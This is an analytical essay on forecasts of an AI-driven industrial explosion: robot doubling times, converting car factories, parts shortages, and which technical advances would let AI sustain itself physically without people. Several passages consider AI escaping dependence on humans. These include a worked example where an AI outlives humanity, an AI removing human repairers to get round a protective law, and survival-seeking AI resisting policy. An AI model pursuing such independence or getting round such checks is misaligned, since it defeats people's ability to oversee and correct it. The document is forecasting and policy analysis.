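This economy takes far longer to double than a robot takes to pay for itself, because it also has to copy its buildings, machine tools and metalworks. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot would cost $30,000 and do about $260,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. But robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output, while construction and machinery make up more than a third. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise only from 11 months to 18.

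Binder's calculation is much better than either of Forethought's, but it treats everything an industry makes as interchangeable. A dollar of machinery counts the same whether it is part of a lathe or a lithography machine, so the model could show machinery growing quickly while the economy lacked one machine that only a few firms know how to make. The model also assumes that robots can do every job and that the economy doesn't trade with other countries, although American factories import many of their parts.

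The doubling times in the table apply to an economy already arranged for growth, and today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take if full automation became possible at once and living standards didn't fall. Machinery and metal production could double within months, since both industries are small compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity would take longest because the industry is already large and power stations are expensive. With plausible delays and rates of saving, energy output would double in four to five years, then double again in about half that time.

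The model projects about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight, if factories run day and night. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and a house contains little that a factory needs. Binder acknowledges that the change could take longer if investors were slow to move their money, or less time if industry had already automated much of its work before AI could do everything.

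### How growth could speed up

Forethought expects each doubling of the number of robots to take less time than the last, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. If robots come to need half as much labor to build, the same workforce can build twice as many a year, so the growth rate doubles.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly manufacturers learn. Forethought cites an estimate that, across the American economy as a whole, production has to double three times for costs to halve. Estimates for particular industries mostly range from one to ten doublings, although computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling. Forethought thinks the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

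Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this went on forever, the number of robots would become infinite after

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years.

That is impossible, so something would have to stop the acceleration. The acceleration might also start more slowly than the cost figures suggest. A factory that finds cheaper suppliers can halve the price of a robot without building it any faster, and concrete takes the same time to set however many factories have been built.

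Forethought estimates the maximum speed at which robots could multiply by looking at how fast organisms do. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, while rats take about six weeks. Forethought therefore suggests that the shortest plausible doubling time for robots is days or weeks.

The paper also considers whether a shortage of energy would stop robots from improving that much. It estimates that 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as companies have made so far. Extending the cost trends over that range gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones, and less than a second on the most optimistic. The last figure is absurd, which suggests that the trends aren't reliable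 so far beyond the evidence.

Fruit flies and rats are also poor models for a robot economy, because they eat food that other organisms have made, while a robot economy would have to make its own steel. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, used the better examples of grass and algae in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Grass can double every few weeks and algae in a few hours, with little more than sunlight and water, though neither has to make motors or computer chips.

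One reader of Forethought's note argued that energy would limit a solar-powered factory to slower doublings. If Binder's disposable panels worked, they would allow doublings in a few weeks, so energy alone doesn't rule out the upper end of Forethought's range, though doubling in days would be much harder.

### Turning car factories into robot factories

Manufacturers could save time at the start by converting factories they already have. Todd's estimate begins with the 90 million cars the world makes each year, which weigh about 1,500 kg each. Todd assumes that half of that manufacturing capacity, measured by weight, could go into robots weighing 80 kg:

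90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd rounds this up to a billion and thinks manufacturers might reach that output in under five years. Without the car factories, output would have to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, which would take about 17 years if it doubled annually. Todd guesses that a superintelligence could make the growth two to ten times as fast as any in the past.

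Weight is a doubtful basis for this estimate because a robot has many more precision moving parts per kilogram than a car. Epoch AI compares factories by floor space instead. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot each year, and Epoch estimates that a robot factory would make about 0.09 humanoids. At that rate, if every car factory in the world were converted, they would produce roughly 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

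Even 80 million robots would need far more parts than suppliers make today. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the precise gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. Epoch AI calculates that current world production of reducers could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Todd's 840 million would need nearly 1,700 times as many reducers. Batteries are less of a problem. At 2 kilowatt-hours each, 840 million robots would use about 85% of the world's current battery production, and the converted factories would no longer need batteries for cars.

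A more pessimistic reader told Todd that a car factory is limited by its whole network of suppliers, that workers still build comparably precise machines by hand, and that moving robots from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the parts, because reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip making and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. It thinks that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, factories could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. This estimate assumes human managers and workers, and mostly leaves out help from the robots themselves.

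Kokotajlo guesses that if people treated humanoid robots as the key to winning a world war, annual production might grow about tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. If superintelligent AI directed everything and governments removed the legal obstacles, he guesses reaching a billion a year might take about one year.

Even the slower guess exceeds wartime growth rates. Epoch AI finds that during the Second World War, American production grew 2.8-fold a year for fighters, about 4.5-fold for tanks and about 4.7-fold for synthetic rubber. Kokotajlo acknowledges that aircraft production slowed after an early surge. The faster guess depends almost entirely on how much a superintelligence could shorten the time needed to build and equip factories, which we can't determine from historical examples.

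*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with several colleagues, is less extreme. In it, superintelligent AIs plan new industrial zones in the United States and China in 2028 and instruct human workers through phones and glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year if it were fully independent, but it grows faster because it can buy materials and equipment from outside. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, factories in the scenario convert to new production about five times as fast as factories did in the Second World War.

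The notes also support the one-year doubling with a rough calculation. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. Judging by the weight of the Empire State Building, the factory probably weighs well under a million tons, so it makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory mostly assembles parts from elsewhere, and the calculation leaves out the weight of the steelworks and other suppliers. Cars are also much easier to make than the machines in a car factory. Binder's tables include the suppliers and still give about a year, so they support the scenario's figure better than this calculation does.

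A million robots a month would be 12 million a year, slightly more than Epoch AI thinks plausible for two years later with humans in charge. The scenario therefore depends on superintelligence arriving in time and overcoming the shortage of parts very quickly.

### The record so far

How fast robot numbers have grown depends on which robots one counts. The world's total stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought. City News Service reports that Chinese companies were expected to ship 62,500 humanoid robots in 2026, up from about 18,000 in 2025. At that rate, shipments would double about every seven months.

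Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers worldwide made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, though this figure is uncertain. It finds that output had been doubling every six months, but it trusts the trend for four-legged robots more, because companies buy those for jobs such as inspection and security. Production of four-legged robots reached about 81,000 in 2025 and was doubling every ten months. Production of robot arms, a much older industry, takes about eight years to double.

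Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million means multiplying by a thousand, which takes ten doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|
| 6 months, the recent trend in humanoid output | 5 years |
| 1 year, Forethought's rough starting figure | 10 years |
| 1 year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| 6 years, the recent figure for all robots | 60 years |

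A doubling time of two years instead of one adds a decade, so whether people consume part of the output, as in Binder's bottom row, matters as much as any technical question. Lee thinks an AI civilisation might need hundreds of millions of bodies, but that would take only another doubling or two, so the number of robots needed affects the date much less than how fast the number grows.

### Materials, construction time, demand and regulation

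Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that such forecasts implicitly assume AI won't be able to replace human labour. This is a fair reply to forecasts based on the AI of 2023, but it doesn't answer more specific objections.

Raw materials would get more expensive as miners used up the best deposits. But Binder finds that needing two or three times as much equipment per ton of metal would barely affect growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a bigger problem, since a fourfold expansion of the economy would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar power with batteries, or to nuclear power, would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 17 or 18. There could still be a shortage of some minor material that one industry can't do without, which these averages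 wouldn't show.

Construction takes time too. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an average wait of two years between paying for a building and using it lengthens the doubling time from 11 to 17 months. Delays matter more at the beginning, when the economy has few of the factories it needs. An average delay of up to half a year lengthens the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four.

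Somebody also has to want all this output. Todd expects demand for a billion robots a year if they can replace human workers, but much less if they are clumsy. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, enough demand for about three doublings. After that, growth would depend more on countries and companies reinvesting to keep up with one another. An AI that controlled its own industry could keep expanding without customers if it had a reason to.

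Governments could forbid or delay much of this. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine arguments against very rapid growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it. It leaves some questions open, including how strictly governments would regulate AI.

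Binder argues that bans wouldn't last because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer and stronger than its neighbours. *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder, makes the same point. But this holds only if an automated economy could start almost anywhere. If it needs advanced chips that only a few countries can make, those countries could hold it back for a long time by agreement. A forum user who shared the interview by Moorhouse (2026) thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That seems right, since the tables can't be used to predict whether governments will permit one or whether AI will master every job.

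The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that depend on one another, so a few slow tasks can limit the whole economy, much as slow experiments limit research under Amdahl's law. Binder answers that people freed from automated jobs could do the remaining work until engineers had automated that too. This is a good answer for an economy that includes people, but an AI working alone would not have these workers.

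## Which technical advances would change the estimates most

An AI working alone would have to do every indispensable job in its production chain, so an advance in one job helps little while another remains impossible. The table ranks seven advances by how much each would bring forward the date when AI could act physically without people, or widen what it could do. The order is a judgement and ignores how soon each advance is likely to come. The top-ranked advance is among the least likely to come soon.

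| Rank | Advance | What it would make possible | What would count as having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programmable biological manufacturing | Self-sufficiency without most mines, factories and robots, if the AI could still get computers | Cells, or machines like them, that grow without human care and build strong materials, motors and electronics to order |
| 2 | Learning a new physical task from a few trials | Robots that people build and repair could do nearly any job with nobody on site | A robot that masters an unfamiliar repair in about ten attempts, at a site it has never seen |
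| 3 | A simpler way to make adequate chips | Self-sufficiency, once robots can run the rest of the chain | A plant that makes usable chips as well as its own machines and materials |
| 4 | Much smaller hardware for a capable mind | Decades of survival on existing chips, and robots that need no data centre | Expert-level work from one gaming card |
| 5 | Robots that repair one another | Years of robot work without human mechanics, while spare parts last | A group of robots that runs for a year with no human touching them |
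| 6 | Durable, touch-sensitive hands | Robots, still built and repaired by people, in jobs that people now do by feel | A hand that lasts several million loaded grasps and can plug in a connector it cannot see |
| 7 | General-purpose automated laboratories | No new independence directly, but faster progress on everything above | A laboratory that carries out unfamiliar experiments and clears up its own spills |

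### Biology and the laboratories it needs

Biological manufacturing would change the estimates most because it could replace many industries at once. Cells already gather their own energy and materials and copy themselves, so an AI that could program them to build what it needed would need few mines or factories. More limited versions, such as microbes that make a chemical in a tank, would change the estimates far less because people build and clean the tank.

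Forecasts for this advance range from a year or two after superhuman AIs become numerous (Cotra) to decades (Lee). In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also imagines AI software eventually running inside bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon, which would also solve the problem of making computers. Neither Cotra nor Lee sets out the engineering steps, and Drexler's 30-year forecast for assemblers has already failed. The possibility justifies giving a wide range of dates without moving the middle of the range very far.

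Automated laboratories would help an AI develop biological machinery, but they rank last because they produce knowledge and samples rather than an industry. Cultures would still take time to grow, however good the robots were. *Robotic Dexterity* (Read, 2024) makes the case for a research programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It lists preparing laboratory samples among the jobs that better robot hands could take over, and notes that this could let AI both design and perform experiments. It forecasts only a medium increase in laboratory robots, compared with a high one in warehouses, and gives no date for a laboratory without people.

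### Learning a job from a few attempts

Quick learning would help at every stage of the AI production chain. Robots could do odd jobs for which nobody had collected training data, and an AI could rediscover much of the tacit knowledge that Lee expects it to lack. Today's robots learn far more slowly. Those at ZhaoFeng's bearing factory needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn one kind of job.

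Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, nevertheless expects that within two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. Gajewski argues in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that once robots can perform single movements reliably, existing AI will be able to combine them. The same article reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed to control machines, could teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. General reasoning can evidently replace some practice, though mistakes matter less in a painting than in wiring.

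Manufacturers are more cautious. City News Service reports that humanoids aren't expected to do wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car factories for at least another eight years. This counts against Gajewski's forecast, because building robots involves a lot of wiring. Yang Ping, chief executive of a new Chinese company that makes robot hands, expects the hands to be used on a large scale in three to five years, but only for a limited range of tasks. Yang told 杨 (2026), in *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？*, that a hand trained in a factory may be no good at cooking.

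A reader of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* suggested that accurate simulators could speed up robot learning by letting robots practise almost without limit. Writing such a simulator mostly takes programming and physics, which AI is already good at. If this worked, robots could improve quickly without millions of hours of new recordings.

### Chips, or a mind that needs fewer of them

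A simpler way to make chips ranks third because chips are the hardest part of the chain to reproduce. "Adequate" chips could be slow and waste power, as long as they ran the AI. Byrnes's slow electron-beam machines might be enough to make them. But companies have little commercial reason to build a simple chip factory around these machines, so an AI might have to develop one itself. The closest thing to a roadmap is Metzger and colleagues' plan for a lunar industry, which depends on another couple of decades of progress in robotics.

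An AI that ran on smaller hardware would still need chips, but it might not need new ones for decades. Byrnes gives 85% odds that a gaming PC from 2033 could run such an AI. He assumes that people already know how to build it, so he is estimating how much computing is enough, not when they will discover how.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how unevenly these advances combine. Everyone dies, leaving an AI with a million graphics cards that each last six years in use and keep well in storage. The AI needs 10,000 minds to direct its robots, and each mind needs 100 cards. The cards will last

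1,000,000 × 6 / (10,000 × 100) = 6 years.

Restarting chip production would take the AI 20 years.

| Advance | Cards last | New chips arrive after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 20 years | Fails |
| Perfect hands, which halve the building time | 6 years | 10 years | Fails |
| A simpler chip process, which takes 5 years to set up | 6 years | 5 years | Just succeeds |
| Minds that need only 10 cards | 60 years | 20 years | Succeeds |
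| Minds that need only 10 cards, and perfect hands | 60 years | 10 years | Succeeds with more time to spare |

Robots with perfect dexterity would speed up the rebuilding, but they wouldn't give the AI more time before its existing chips ran out, and they would make no difference if it couldn't make chips at all. Smaller AI models would need fewer chips, so the supply would last long enough for even clumsy robots to finish. The AI could also make its chips last longer by running fewer models, but then the rebuilding would probably go more slowly.

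### Hands and repairs

The example assumes that the robots last as long as the cards. Today's robots wouldn't, partly because their hands wear out. Dong Qinpeng of the warehouse-robot company Geek+ says in *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026) that a warehouse robot grasps things 8,000 to 10,000 times a day. Leading hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, so they may break after about a month. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, concludes that durability, not the number of joints, is now the main constraint, and that industry needs hands that last a million cycles. Even those would wear out in about four months at the rate Dong describes.

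Robot hands with many joints and a sense of touch are expensive and wear out quickly. One manufacturer told 杨 that they cost more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and last from a few weeks to two or three months in continuous factory work. If each hand lasted two months, a two-handed robot would use 12 a year, and 10,000 such robots would need 120,000 hands a year. 杨 cites a market forecast that Chinese sales will be about 70,000 hands in 2026 and 430,000 in 2030.

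Durable hands still rank only sixth, because there are ways to work around hands that wear out. Dong says two-fingered grippers hardly wear out, although they can't handle everything in a warehouse, and Geek+ chose three fingers as a compromise. Hands are also getting easier to repair. Yang Ping's company has announced a hand whose artificial tendons take three minutes to replace. *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation* (Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson, 2026) describes a touch-sensing fingertip with a replaceable cartridge, which improved durability more than a hundredfold in accelerated laboratory tests.

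Parts like these would make it easier for robots to repair one another. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder calls this "repair by replacement": one machine pulls out the whole failed module, and another mends or scraps it at a bench. Data centres and airlines already work this way. Installation, maintenance and repair make up only about 6% of the labour in Binder's model, but everything else stops without them. Lee accepts that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could get by with robots that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them, but he thinks it would need far more.

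The ability of robots to repair each other ranks above better hands because it would keep them working for years on stored parts. It ranks below quick learning because robots that learned quickly and had adequate hands would mostly be able to do repairs too. Gajewski's two-year forecast is the most closely related one available, but it concerns assembly, which is easier than finding and fixing a fault.

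Experts disagree about how good robot hands already are. Hindustan Times reports that the best match or surpass human dexterity. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects "deployable dexterity" to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Both could be right if the best hands are too fragile or expensive to deploy. *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that competition among Chinese suppliers is cutting prices, but that developers still have to show that the hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

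ARIA's target is more ambitious than Brooks's forecast. The goal in Read's 2024 document is "transformative change" in robotic manipulation within five years, including robots that can handle delicate or floppy objects for long periods without specialist repairs. ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* reports that the programme now has £94 million and is trying to turn its components into complete systems. Past optimism about touch sensing is a reason for doubt, and *Tactile Robotics* (2025) quotes an earlier review's joke that the technology "always seems to be a few years away from widespread utility".

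Read also argues that a robot's hands may be poor even if a person can do a job with them by remote control, because the person's brain may be compensating. Engineers tend to blame the software for any failures in such cases, but a better hand might need much simpler control. This is a good reason to improve the hands of today's robots. An AI as capable as a person could compensate in the same way, so better hands should become less valuable as AI improves.

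### What Cotra and Lee would watch

Cotra and Lee largely agree on four indicators: how many robots there are, what they cost, how easy they are to repair and how skilful their hands are. Cotra would like to see improvement in robot hands graphed beside production of humanoid robots.

| Indicator | Recent evidence | What would suggest earlier dates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | Chinese humanoid shipments of about 18,000 in 2025 and an expected 62,500 in 2026 (City News Service) | Continued rapid growth, with most robots doing paid work |
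| Cost | A 72% fall in the average price of Unitree's humanoids from 2023 to 2025, to 166,400 yuan (Hindustan Times) | Similar falls for robots that can do heavy work |
| Ease of repair | Complex hands that last weeks or months in continuous factory work | Published repair records that show long working lives and little human maintenance |
| Skill of hands | Conflicting expert opinions | Steady gains on a common test |

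The number of robots and their cost are changing quickly, but Lee worried most about repair, which companies publish the least about. An average price can also fall because customers buy smaller models. A common test for robotic hands may be available sooner. Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose one in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*. It scores what a hand can do, because researchers have used the word "dexterity" inconsistently.

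Cotra and Lee disagree about whether specialised automation should count. If fixed arms and driverless trucks took over most of the work in chip factories and mines by 2030 while humanoid sales stalled, Cotra would see her forecast coming true, but Lee would see companies building more factories around the people who still did the last 1%. He calls humanoids the "canary in the coal mine" because they could replace those people without anyone redesigning the workplace.

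Cotra proposes mapping the AI production chain. A researcher would find out what people and machines each do at TSMC, in power stations and at every other stage, then estimate how many bodies, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AIs, and how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Repeating the exercise would show whether specialised machines were removing the need for people or only raising output per person.

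### Engineering studies that assume plenty of AI

A map of today's industry can't show how an AI might redesign it. Epoch AI therefore wants more "exploratory engineering", which means working out a detailed and plausible route to a technology that nobody has built. Researchers would define one technology concretely and state their assumptions about AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and which actuators they control. They would then estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology or what resources it would need, and vary the assumptions to see which ones matter.

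Epoch AI argues that the estimates don't require predicting what a superintelligence would do, which some people say is impossible. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. A study that found no quick route for the expert-level AIs wouldn't rule one out for a superintelligence, but it would show which extra ability the superintelligence needed, and people could then debate that.

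The simple chip factory would be an excellent subject for a study, which could list the machines and pure materials required and estimate the robot labour for each, with the AI's hardware needs as one of the assumptions. The result could move chip-making considerably up or down the ranking, but it wouldn't give a date by itself. Epoch AI's example of earlier work is a study by Armstrong and Sandberg. They argued from the physics of self-copying probes that humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe within decades, without predicting that it would.

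### What could push the dates later

Improving robot learning could become too expensive. In EgoScale, a project Pei describes, each tenfold increase in the hours of human recordings reduced a model's error by the same amount. On that trend, going from 10,000 hours to 100,000 would help only as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000 did. Better data may help more than extra data. In another project, 10,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves were more useful than two million hours of web video. But Pei finds little evidence that skills involving contact, once learned with one hand, work on a differently shaped hand without further training, so companies that keep redesigning their robots' hands may have to keep collecting new data.

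Parts could also run short. A hand with many joints contains 16 to 20 motors, each 6 to 8 millimetres across, so a million two-handed robots would need 32 to 40 million of them, excluding spares. A few European suppliers lead the market for these motors. Chinese versions cost less than half as much but are still worse at the smallest sizes. New American restrictions may worsen any shortage. Machine Design's *Robot Hardware Reset* (2026) reports that they are increasing demand for robots built in the United States, but Bethel notes that even robots assembled there get most of their motors and sensors from abroad.

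In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks gives a more general reason to expect delay. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, software often takes another 20 to spread, and hardware takes longer still. If good touch needs a new idea, this pattern fits Lee's forecast much better than Cotra's. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think "this time is different". The history supports Brooks on factories and customers, but it is weaker evidence about research, because humans did the research in all those cases and Cotra expects AI to do it from now on.

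Governments could also deliberately delay self-sufficient AI. Yamakawa suggests that humanity might do this because AI systems that need people's physical work have a reason to cooperate with them, but warns that systems that wanted to survive might resist and that the policy could make relations between people and AI more hostile.

A law might reserve the repair of chip-making machines for people. By Cotra's definition, which depends on what people have handed over to AI, this would postpone self-sufficiency for as long as companies obeyed the law and the AI had no other source of chips. The law's protection would depend on how quickly robots could learn the reserved jobs. An AI that got rid of the repairers would probably run out of working machines if robots needed years of practice, but it could take over the work before its spare chips ran out if they needed only ten attempts. Binder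 expects competition between countries to defeat attempts to hold back automation, but countries might find this kind of law easier to maintain than a ban on robots, because keeping people in a few critical jobs would cost much less.
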